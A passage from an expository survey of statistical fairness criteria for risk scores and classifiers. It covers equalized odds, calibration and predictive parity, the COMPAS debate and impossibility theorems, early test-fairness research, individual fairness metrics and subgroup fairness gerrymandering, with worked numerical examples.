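A defender can answer that a bank's files, unlike the coin labels, don't contain everything there is to know. If the files contain less information about one group because lenders neglected it, the group's higher error rates are evidence of a fault that the bank could repair. This is a good reason to investigate unequal error rates, but not to equalize them by moving thresholds. It also suggests examining borderline cases directly. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on systems in commercial use, compares groups by prevalence at the threshold, which is the share of actual positives among cases that score close to the cut-off. Such a test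 would find no double standard in the court example.

### Does a higher false positive rate wrong anyone?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two class sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. However, the false positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is 10% (two in 20) in section 1 and 40% (four in 10) in section 2.

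Filbert, a section 2 student who deserved an A and got a B, complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long replies that the teacher would have marked his paper in the same way there. His argument runs as follows:

1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfair procedure based on it.
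3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long adds that equalizing the rates can require absurd changes, such as raising marks in section 2 merely because more of its papers deserve a B. He also imagines a programme that pays cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in the COMPAS data have a higher base rate of rearrest, so equalizing false positive rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them and paying fewer of them.

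Long suggests that the criterion seems attractive because it resembles a fair lottery. If a trip must exclude 30 of 150 people who are all known to be eligible, each should face the same 20% chance of being left out. But a judge doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble and can only act on the evidence about each one.

Filbert's case depends on which probability counts as his risk. Among papers marked B, 20% deserved an A in either section. Among papers that deserved an A, the share marked B differs greatly between the sections. Moving Filbert's paper wouldn't change what is written in it, so the 40% is not a risk that section 2 imposed on him, and on this point Long seems right. (His example is less tidy than it looks, because an A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 and only 60% in section 2.)

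The first premise is weaker when group membership affects what a person's record shows. A reliable borrower may have no credit history because banks never lent to people like her. She has a reason to wish she belonged to the other group, since her file would then show how reliable she is. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, so that unequal error rates leave someone preferring the other group's position.

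In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the rival view that fairness requires only that a score mean the same thing in each group, arguing that people don't apply that standard to ordinary hiring. Long himself accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Each needless detention may do more harm in a community that already has many of them, which would justify a higher threshold for detention there. A gap in these rates between groups can also be a sign of a faulty score or of deeper inequality.

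### Use of the criterion in 2025 and 2026

Equalized odds is still used despite these objections. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies it and statistical parity as two common measures. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) adopts it as the fairness requirement in a method for editing trained models, and *CAFP* (2026) proves a limit on how far predictions can violate it after a particular correction. These papers mostly take the criterion as given. The welfare derivation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defends it more fully, but only for cases where errors are equally harmful to both groups.

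Enforcing the criterion exactly has another drawback, because it often means deciding some cases at random (Small, Sokol and colleagues, *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, 2024). Meeting it also does not establish that a model is fair, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of such criteria can. The proof represents the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a measurement of that vector in one direction. A finite list covers only some of the directions, so a model can meet every criterion on it while the groups still differ in a direction that none of the criteria measures.

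## Calibration, and why it conflicts with equal error rates

Equalized odds compares predictions within the rows of the confusion table, which group people by their actual outcome. A parole board deciding a case knows only the prediction, so it can use only the columns. It needs to know whether a score of 0.30 indicates the same probability of reoffending for a man as for a woman. Researchers call this property calibration for scores and predictive parity for yes-or-no predictions.

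A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group with score r, a share r turns out positive:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a.

If 200 women and 500 men have a score of 0.30, then 60 of the women and 150 of the men should fail on parole. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* uses a weaker version of calibration, in which the share of people with a given score who fail must be the same in each group but need not equal the score r. This suits scores that aren't probabilities, such as marks from 1 to 10. But it also allows half of the people with a score of 0.30 to fail in each group, and a parole board that read the score as a probability would then underestimate the risk equally for women and men.

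Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

The parole tables violate this criterion, because predictions of failure are correct for 60% of the women and 75% of the men. Berk and colleagues use a stricter criterion that also requires predictions of success to be equally reliable. The "tuned" table for the men meets only this added requirement, since predictions of success are correct 60% of the time for both sexes.

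A calibrated score with only two values, such as the 20% and 60% risks in the court example, also satisfies predictive parity. A score with more values may not, because positive predictions include everyone above the threshold, whatever their exact scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 | 60 of 100 fail | 180 of 300 fail |
| Score 0.9 | 270 of 300 fail | 90 of 100 fail |
| Everyone above the threshold | 330 of 400 fail (82.5%) | 270 of 400 fail (67.5%) |

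These scores are calibrated in both groups, but predictive parity does not hold because more of group 1 is far above the threshold. Conversely, predictive parity can hold without calibration. Suppose each group has 100 people with a score of 0.6 and 100 with a score of 0.8, all above the threshold. In one group, 60 of those with the lower score and 80 of those with the higher score fail, so the scores are calibrated. In the other group these numbers are reversed, so people with the lower score fail more often. The positive predictive value is still 70% in both groups.

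### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was a product of the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software turned the answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In May 2016 the non-profit news organization ProPublica published a study of these scores. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines a reoffender as someone whose new offence led to a jail booking within two years, not counting traffic tickets or missed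 court dates. The reporters treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
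| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

In the accompanying news story, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS falsely flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. They also published the figures in the last row, which the company based its defence on.

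Northpointe replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity, since a medium or high score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Berk and colleagues report that the company also claimed "accuracy equity", because the AUC was the same for both groups.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published another reply in September 2016, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp worked for the office that runs the federal courts' own risk assessment, though the three said they were not advocating for COMPAS. They objected that ProPublica had reduced three risk levels to two. This matters little, because ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores as predictions, and the false positive rates were then 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. Their criticism of ProPublica for interpreting a result with a p-value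 of 0.0578 in a sample of over 10,000 was stronger, but that result came from a side analysis. They also said that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, which is at least as much a criticism of Broward County as of ProPublica.

Flores and colleagues objected mainly to ProPublica's idea of bias. Under their professional standards, psychologists decide whether a test is biased by checking whether a given score predicts the same result in each group. Flores and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 black and white defendants in this way.

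| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The scores are roughly calibrated in the weaker sense. Where they deviate, they slightly understate the risk for black defendants compared with white defendants in the same category, so by this standard they are not biased against black defendants.

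Both sides used arrests as the outcome. Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in rearrest rates reflect defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system, not a fault in the test. But checking calibration against arrests cannot reveal whether unequal policing has distorted the arrest data.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica had left out people it couldn't follow for two years, but kept those among them who had already reoffended. The error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, for the same reason that doubling a row of the parole table left those rates alone. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. If the surplus reoffenders had typical scores and made up the same proportion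 of reoffenders in both groups, the corrected positive predictive values would be about 54% for black defendants and 50% for white defendants. The scores would still come close to predictive parity, but would be less reliable than either side thought.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the measures used by the two sides are mathematically linked. In a group of n people with base rate p, np fail and n(1 − p) succeed. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

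1. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who fail, so TP = np(1 − FNR).
2. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP / n(1 − p). Substituting the first two lines gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the women on parole, p is 0.5, so the formula gives 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4. For the men, p is two-thirds, so it gives 2 × (0.25/0.75) × 0.6 = 0.4. Both results match the table.

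If two groups have different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, so at least one of the other three quantities normally has to differ too. Suppose the board wanted the men's model to have the women's PPV of 0.6 and FNR of 0.4. The men's false positive rate would then be 2 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.8. The model would correctly predict failure for 600 of the 1,000 men who fail. For these to be 60% of its predictions of failure, it would also have to predict failure for 400 of the 500 men who succeed.

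| What the men's model has in common with the women's | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR and FPR (the original table) | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV and FNR | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| PPV and FPR | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Any two of the three can match, but the last two options make no sense in this example. Since 67% of all the men fail, a model whose predictions of failure are right only 60% of the time does worse than picking men at random. A sensible board that wanted predictive parity would instead flag fewer women, only those at highest risk, so that predictions of failure were as reliable for women as for men. The error rates would then differ in the other direction, and the model would miss more of the women who fail.

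In the COMPAS data, p/(1 − p) is 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. If both groups had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), the false positive rate would be 1.63 times as high for black defendants. For example, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. Equalizing the false positive rates at 30% with the same PPV would mean missing 57% of black reoffenders and 30% of white ones.

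The actual false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, more than the base rates alone explain. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV. Predictive parity therefore made some imbalance unavoidable but did not determine its exact size.

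A model can avoid this conflict if it never flags anyone who would succeed. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, and its false negative rates can also be equal whatever the base rates. Such a model would still violate Berk and colleagues' stricter criterion. For example, if it flagged 60% of the people who fail, its predictions of success would be right for 71% of the women and 56% of the men.

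Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a medium or high score. Using ProPublica's rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. The gap would be about 2.4 months among people who would reoffend. If a high score led to extra help instead of extra punishment, the same differences would favour black defendants.

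### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result depends on choosing a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They combined calibration within groups with two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores. Balance for the positive class requires people who turn out positive to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who turn out negative. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

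The short proof treats scores as points handed out to people. Among 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.30, the scores add up to 30 points and 30 people fail. The same holds at every other score, so the points in a group add up to the number of its members who fail. Let y be the average score of those who fail and x the average score of those who succeed. In a group of N people with base rate p,

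N(1 − p)x + Npy = Np, and therefore x(1 − p) = p(1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Dividing by 1 − p gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p), so the right-hand side must also be the same in both. This happens only if p is equal in the two groups or y = 1. If y = 1, then x = 0, so everyone who fails gets a score of 1 and everyone who succeeds gets 0.

In the parole example, the women's scores must add up to 500 and the men's to 1,000. Suppose that people who fail have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. The women who fail then account for 350 of the women's points, leaving 150 for the 500 women who succeed, an average of 0.3. The men who fail account for 700 of the men's points, leaving 300 for the 500 men who succeed, an average of 0.6. Men who would succeed on parole therefore have, on average, twice the score of women who would.

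Both exceptions are real but of little practical use. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between individuals, and nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced or whether they used the protected attribute, so it also applies to a judge who writes down probabilities by intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues note that Northpointe's researchers had already observed how hard it is to equalize error rates when base rates differ, and the theorem explains why.

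Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The closer the conditions are to holding exactly, the closer the base rates must be to equal or prediction to perfect. The theorem doesn't give a simple figure for how close is close enough, but one can be calculated from the proof. If a perfectly calibrated score has the same average, y, for reoffenders in both groups, and the groups have the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, then the average scores of people who don't reoffend differ by 0.40 × (1 − y). When y is 0.6, the gap is 0.16. Reducing it to 0.01 would require an average score of about 0.975 for reoffenders, far higher than any such instrument achieves.

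Calibration also conflicts with statistical parity when groups have different base rates. The average of a calibrated score in a group equals the group's base rate, so the groups' average scores must differ too.

### Berk's arraignment data

Berk and colleagues looked for the conflict in data on 13,396 black and 6,604 white people at arraignment, the hearing at which a magistrate decides whom to release before trial. They counted an arrest for a violent crime within 21 months as a positive. They trained a separate random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, for each group. They optimized the white model for accuracy, then tuned the black model until its predictions of no violent arrest were about as reliable as those of the white model.

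| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest (share of the group) | 89% | 94% |
| Predictions of no violent arrest that came true | 93% | 94% |
| False negative rate | 49% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 2% |

The predictions were about equally reliable, but the error rates were very different. Among people who would not be arrested for violence, black people were 12 times as likely as white people to be flagged as dangerous. Berk and colleagues take this as evidence that the conflict matters in practice.

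The size of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different choice of models could have produced a much smaller one. The rounded figures imply that the white model flagged only about 2% of white people, while the black model flagged about 27% of black people. Predicting no violent arrest for every white person would also have been right 94% of the time, so the researchers matched the black model to a figure that the white model could have reached without flagging anyone. If the other terms in Chouldechova's identity were equal, the difference in base rates would produce a ratio of only about 1.9 between the false positive rates. Most of the rest of the gap comes from how readily each model flagged people, which was a choice made in building them. The study still shows how much unfairness of one kind can accompany fairness of another.

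### The same conflict in educational testing

Researchers who studied testing had encountered the problem decades earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought admissions and employment tests under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes the research that followed between 1966 and 1976.

Anne Cleary proposed the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. She used one straight line for all students to predict their college grades from their test scores, and called a test biased if the line consistently predicted too high or too low a grade for some group. This is close to calibration, but for a grade instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Flores and colleagues applied much the same idea to COMPAS. At three colleges, Cleary found little evidence that the SAT was biased in this sense. Larger studies later found that predictions from SAT scores were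 higher than the grades black students actually got, though the grades may have been more biased than the test.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. For predictions of failure on parole, the equivalent ratio is the number of people flagged divided by the number who fail. This is 500/500 = 1 for the women and 800/1,000 = 0.8 for the men, so the model does not meet his criterion. The "tuned" model does, because it flags 1,000 men and so raises their ratio to 1.

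Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form in the same year. Each criterion specifies how strongly the test score may correlate with group membership, given the correlation between group and outcome and the correlation between score and outcome.

| Criterion | Required correlation between score and group | If g = 0.2 and v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | g/v | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | g | 0.2 |
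| No link between score and group once the outcome is known | g × v | 0.1 |
| No link between score and group at all | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly (v = 1) or the outcome is unrelated to group membership (g = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. The third criterion in the table resembles equalized odds, and the last resembles statistical parity. The match with the modern definitions is exact only if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when group membership has only two values.

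In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, the definition now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. Petersen and Novick added equalized odds in 1976 but dismissed it because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. The parole tables satisfy equalized odds even though the groups' base rates differ.

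Research on such definitions then largely stopped. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair. By the mid-1970s, several of the researchers had concluded that each formula contained a value judgment and that people should argue about the values openly. In 1981, the United States Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group. This practice, known as race-norming, is meant to make selection more equal, but it means that the same score no longer has the same meaning for every group. Congress banned it in 1991.

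### Could fairness require only calibration?

One response to the conflict is to argue that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021) argued that calibration within groups is the only familiar statistical criterion that could be a requirement. He gives the example of coins in two rooms, where an algorithm ignores the rooms and uses each coin's true chance of landing heads, but its error rates still differ between the rooms.

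For the same coins, the algorithm meets only calibration of the criteria discussed here. Predictions of heads come true 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so predictive parity fails. Coins that land heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, so balance fails too. The impossibility theorems don't explain these failures, because half the coins land heads in each room. Giving every coin a score of 0.5 would satisfy every criterion, but it would throw away accurate information.

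Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason to insist on calibration. If a score of 0.6 means a 50% risk in one group and a 70% risk in the other, anyone using the score has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

Hellman (2020) took nearly the opposite view, arguing that predictive parity concerns what a decision maker should believe. She argued that fairness is about how people are treated, so the balance between the two kinds of error is more relevant to it. Lippert-Rasmussen objected that people don't demand that the evidence used in ordinary hiring mean the same thing for every group, which also counts against requiring calibration.

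Calibration also guarantees very little, as Corbett-Davies and Goel showed with the case of redlining. Suppose 60% of the applicants in the north of a city would repay a loan and 80% of those in the south, whatever their race. A bank gives everyone their neighbourhood's repayment rate as a score and lends only above 0.7. Its scores are calibrated for both black and white applicants. But suppose half of the northern applicants have steady jobs, and 90% of these people would repay. The bank refuses all of them, although they are safer than the average southern applicant it accepts. If most northern residents are black, a bank could use this method to exclude black borrowers on purpose. (Multicalibration, a later criterion that requires calibration in many overlapping subgroups, would catch the problem if one of the subgroups was people with steady jobs.)

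This example doesn't refute Hedden's argument, because he claims only that calibration might be necessary, not that it is enough. But it does weaken his analogy with coins. A coin has one true chance of landing heads, and Hedden's algorithm has access to it. An applicant can have a calibrated score of 0.6 based on neighbourhood alone and another of 0.9 based on neighbourhood and job, so calibration doesn't identify a single correct score. Calibration is a reasonable minimum for a score that officials will read as a probability, but a calibrated score can still be unfair because of information its developers left out.

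### Which criteria can hold together

The impossibility results still allow many combinations of fairness criteria. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven criteria for yes-or-no predictions: statistical parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equally reliable positive predictions, equally reliable negative predictions, equal overall accuracy, and treatment equality. They called a combination possible if a real range of confusion tables and base rates satisfies it. Every pair was possible. They found 12 combinations to which no further criterion can be added, seven pairs and five sets of three.

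That is more encouraging than "impossibility theorem" suggests, but the test doesn't measure how well the resulting model predicts. The men's model that matches the women's PPV and FNR meets two of the criteria, yet its predictions are worse than random guessing. Another approach is to keep calibration and relax equalized odds, for example by requiring only one of the two error rates to be equal.

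*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, by researchers at the Dutch justice ministry, examines two criteria that matter in Dutch practice. In its example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. Each cell gives the figure for experienced workers first.

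| | Preselected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection rates | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Only the random choice satisfies both criteria. The paper proves more generally that when base rates differ, a model can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if it selects people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate.

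The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights tells organizations that use profiling to check whether the people they select for investigation mirror the population. The paper shows that this check is equivalent to statistical parity and recommends comparing base rates before relying on the check. This is sensible where reliable outcome data exist, but a benefits office that has investigated only the people its model selected can't tell whether the base rates differ.

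## Fairness to individuals and to overlapping subgroups

All the criteria so far compare group averages, which can stay equal while individuals fare very differently. Suppose the parole board swaps its decisions for two women who would both stay out of trouble, detaining the one it meant to release and releasing the other. No rate in the parole tables changes, even if the detained woman has almost the same record as the women released. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes such criteria as guarantees to the "average" member of a group.

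A smaller group within a protected group can also be treated unfairly. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a company that wants no customers with AIDS. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 are HIV-positive and five of them have AIDS. The company refuses those five and 495 of the 9,900 HIV-negative people, chosen at random. This is 5% of each group, so statistical parity holds for HIV status, but nobody with AIDS can become a customer.

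### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on pairs of people. It needs a similarity metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 (the same) to 1 (entirely different). It also needs a randomized classifier M, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. M is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

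where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest D is the gap between the two chances of a yes. Two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of a loan.

The metric would be public, and a regulator or a civil rights organization might set it. The firm chooses only a loss function, which measures how bad each decision about each person would be for the firm. Among the classifiers that meet the condition, the firm uses the one with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find this classifier.

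Suppose three people apply to a bank. The distance between Ann and Ben is 0.1, between Ben and Cal 0.3, and between Ann and Cal 0.4.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's expected profit from a loan | $300 | −$100 | −$400 |
| Chance of a loan without the condition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a loan with the condition | 40% | 30% | 0% |

The bank can give Ann a 10% chance of a loan without lending to anyone else. Beyond that, each extra percentage point for Ann earns $3 but forces an extra point for Ben, which loses $1. Once Ann's chance passes 40%, Cal's has to rise as well, which loses another $4 a point, so the bank stops at 40%. Its expected profit falls from $300 to $90.

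Without randomness, the bank would have to treat all three alike, and it would refuse them all because approving them would lose $200. Even with randomness, the bank turns Ann away 60% of the time, although she is a good risk, because she is not different enough from Ben and Cal. The condition limits only how differently the bank treats people, not whom it favors, so a lender looking for customers with poor credit could give Cal the 40% chance and Ann none.

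Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of D based on the ratio of two people's chances instead of the gap between them. This makes the condition a generalization of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the answer to a database query. Under this version, Ann's chance of a loan could be at most e^0.4, or about 1.5, times Cal's, so if Cal had no chance, neither would Ann.

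### When the condition implies statistical parity

Fairness between individuals produces near-equal selection rates if the two groups contain similar people in similar proportions. Dwork and colleagues measure how much the groups differ with the earthmover distance. This is the least work needed to make one group's mix of applicant types match the other's, where work is the share of the group moved from one type to another multiplied by the distance between those types.

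Suppose 50% of group 1 are like Ann, 30% like Ben and 20% like Cal, and the shares in group 2 are 30%, 30% and 40%. Moving 20% of group 1 from Ann's type to Cal's makes the two groups match. The distance between Ann and Cal is 0.4, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Dwork and colleagues proved that this is the largest gap in selection rates that a classifier meeting the condition can produce, and that some classifier reaches it. The bank reaches it here with its own probabilities, giving loans to 29% of group 1 and 21% of group 2.

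If everyone in group 1 were like Ann and everyone in group 2 like Cal, the gap could reach 40 points. To reach parity, an institution would then have to relax the condition for pairs from different groups, as the form of affirmative action described earlier does.

### Finding the metric

The main objection is that nobody knows the right metric. A lending metric built from credit scores, an obvious candidate, inherits any bias in the scores. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that machine learning could supply distances between people in the same group, while comparisons across groups, which people argue about most, may need human insight.

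Later researchers tried to learn the metric from human judgments. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, showed how to approximate it by asking an arbiter a limited number of questions, and how to extend the result to new people. The method assumes that the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) requires only that experts identify pairs of equally deserving people, since they may be unable to quantify similarity.

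Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tested the idea by asking Americans who had served on a jury to judge 200 defendants from the Broward County data. They kept the answers of 20 who passed their checks. Each rated how likely a defendant was to reoffend and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers fitted several metrics to the ratings of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were only slightly better at predicting ratings than ordinary distance between the defendants' features, but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants a third was more like.

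This is weak evidence that people's judgments can supply a fairness metric. The participants rated risk, and earned a bonus for bail decisions that matched what the defendants later did, so the metrics describe perceived risk, not who deserves equal treatment. The participants also disagreed about whether to grant bail at the same perceived risk. One would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants he or she thought extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have granted it to none of theirs.

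*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) described the literature on learning such metrics as still scarce. Some methods don't need a metric, but they still depend on someone to judge similarity by recognizing when a pair of decisions is unfair.

### Two beliefs about what the data measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement between individual and group fairness to beliefs about measurement. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as a student's ability, from the observed space, which contains what an institution can record, such as test scores, and the decision space, which contains the results. Fairness means that people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions, but nobody can observe that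 space, so any guarantee of fairness requires an assumption about it.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people in the observed space nearly match those in the construct space. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so a large gap between them in the observed space comes from how people were measured. Suppose group 1 averages 70 on a test and group 2 averages 60, and a college can either use the scores as they are or add ten points to everyone in group 2.

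| | If the scores are accurate | If the test marks group 2 down by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| College uses the raw scores | Equally able students are treated alike | Group 2 students lose to less able students from group 1 |
| College adds ten points for group 2 | Group 1 students lose to less able students from group 2 | Equally able students are treated alike |

Friedler and colleagues proved the general version. If records accurately reflect the traits that matter for a decision ("what you see is what you get"), a rule that treats people with similar records similarly is fair. If the groups are equal in those traits, a rule that gives the groups similar outcomes is non-discriminatory. This means that the whole process does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. Each kind of rule can fail under the other assumption.

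The proofs are short, and the paper puts more weight on its definitions. The definitions are useful because a designer who applies them has to state a belief that the test scores cannot confirm, since the scores are identical in both columns of the table. But the two assumptions don't cover every case. If half of the ten-point gap were real, both of the college's policies would be wrong. People can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it is a fact, as defenders of parity do when they blame unequal base rates on earlier injustice.

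The distinction has lasted. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ordering people or items fairly, uses it to classify them.

### Never favouring the worse candidate

In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed that a decision maker must never give a worse candidate a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. This rule became known as meritocratic fairness. A firm that already knew every candidate's quality would have no reason to break the rule, so the researchers studied a firm that is still learning it.

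Their setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In the simplest version, a lender chooses one of k groups of applicants in each round and sees only whether that loan succeeds. Each group has a fixed but unknown average return. Ordinary algorithms learn quickly by favouring groups that might turn out to be good, including some that turn out to be worse. The fairness rule forbids this by requiring that, with high probability, the lender never favours one group over another in any round unless the favoured group's average return is higher.

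The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues keeps a confidence interval for each group's return. Suppose a lender's intervals are 0.70 to 0.90 for group A, 0.55 to 0.75 for B and 0.40 to 0.60 for C. B might be as good as A, so the two must have the same chance of being chosen. C might be as good as B, so those two must also have the same chance. The lender therefore has to choose among all three at random, even though A is clearly better than C. More loans narrow the intervals, and once C's no longer overlaps with B's, the lender can drop C permanently.

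These chains make learning slow. Ordinary algorithms start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while this one needs a number proportional to k³. With ten groups, that is 10 versus 1,000, ignoring constants. Joseph and colleagues proved that no algorithm obeying the rule can improve on k³. When applicants also have individual features, the slowdown depends on the kind of formula that links features to returns. It is moderate for linear formulas, but for formulas such as "repays if she has a degree, a clean driving record and no past default", the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

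A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), applies the rule to individuals without reference to groups. Expected return replaces a separate similarity metric, but this also equates merit with the firm's gain. If customers avoid a salesman because of his race, his expected return is lower, and the rule lets the employer treat him as a worse candidate. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) instead compares candidates by their rank within their own group. That makes sense if the groups are equal and the returns are distorted, but it is unfair to individuals if the returns measure merit correctly.

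### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

In November 2017 two teams independently proposed a compromise between group and individual fairness. They kept the statistical criteria but applied them to a very large number of overlapping groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) begins with a classifier that approves only black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination of race and gender, the approvals are as follows.

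| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy statistical parity for race and for sex while approving no black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

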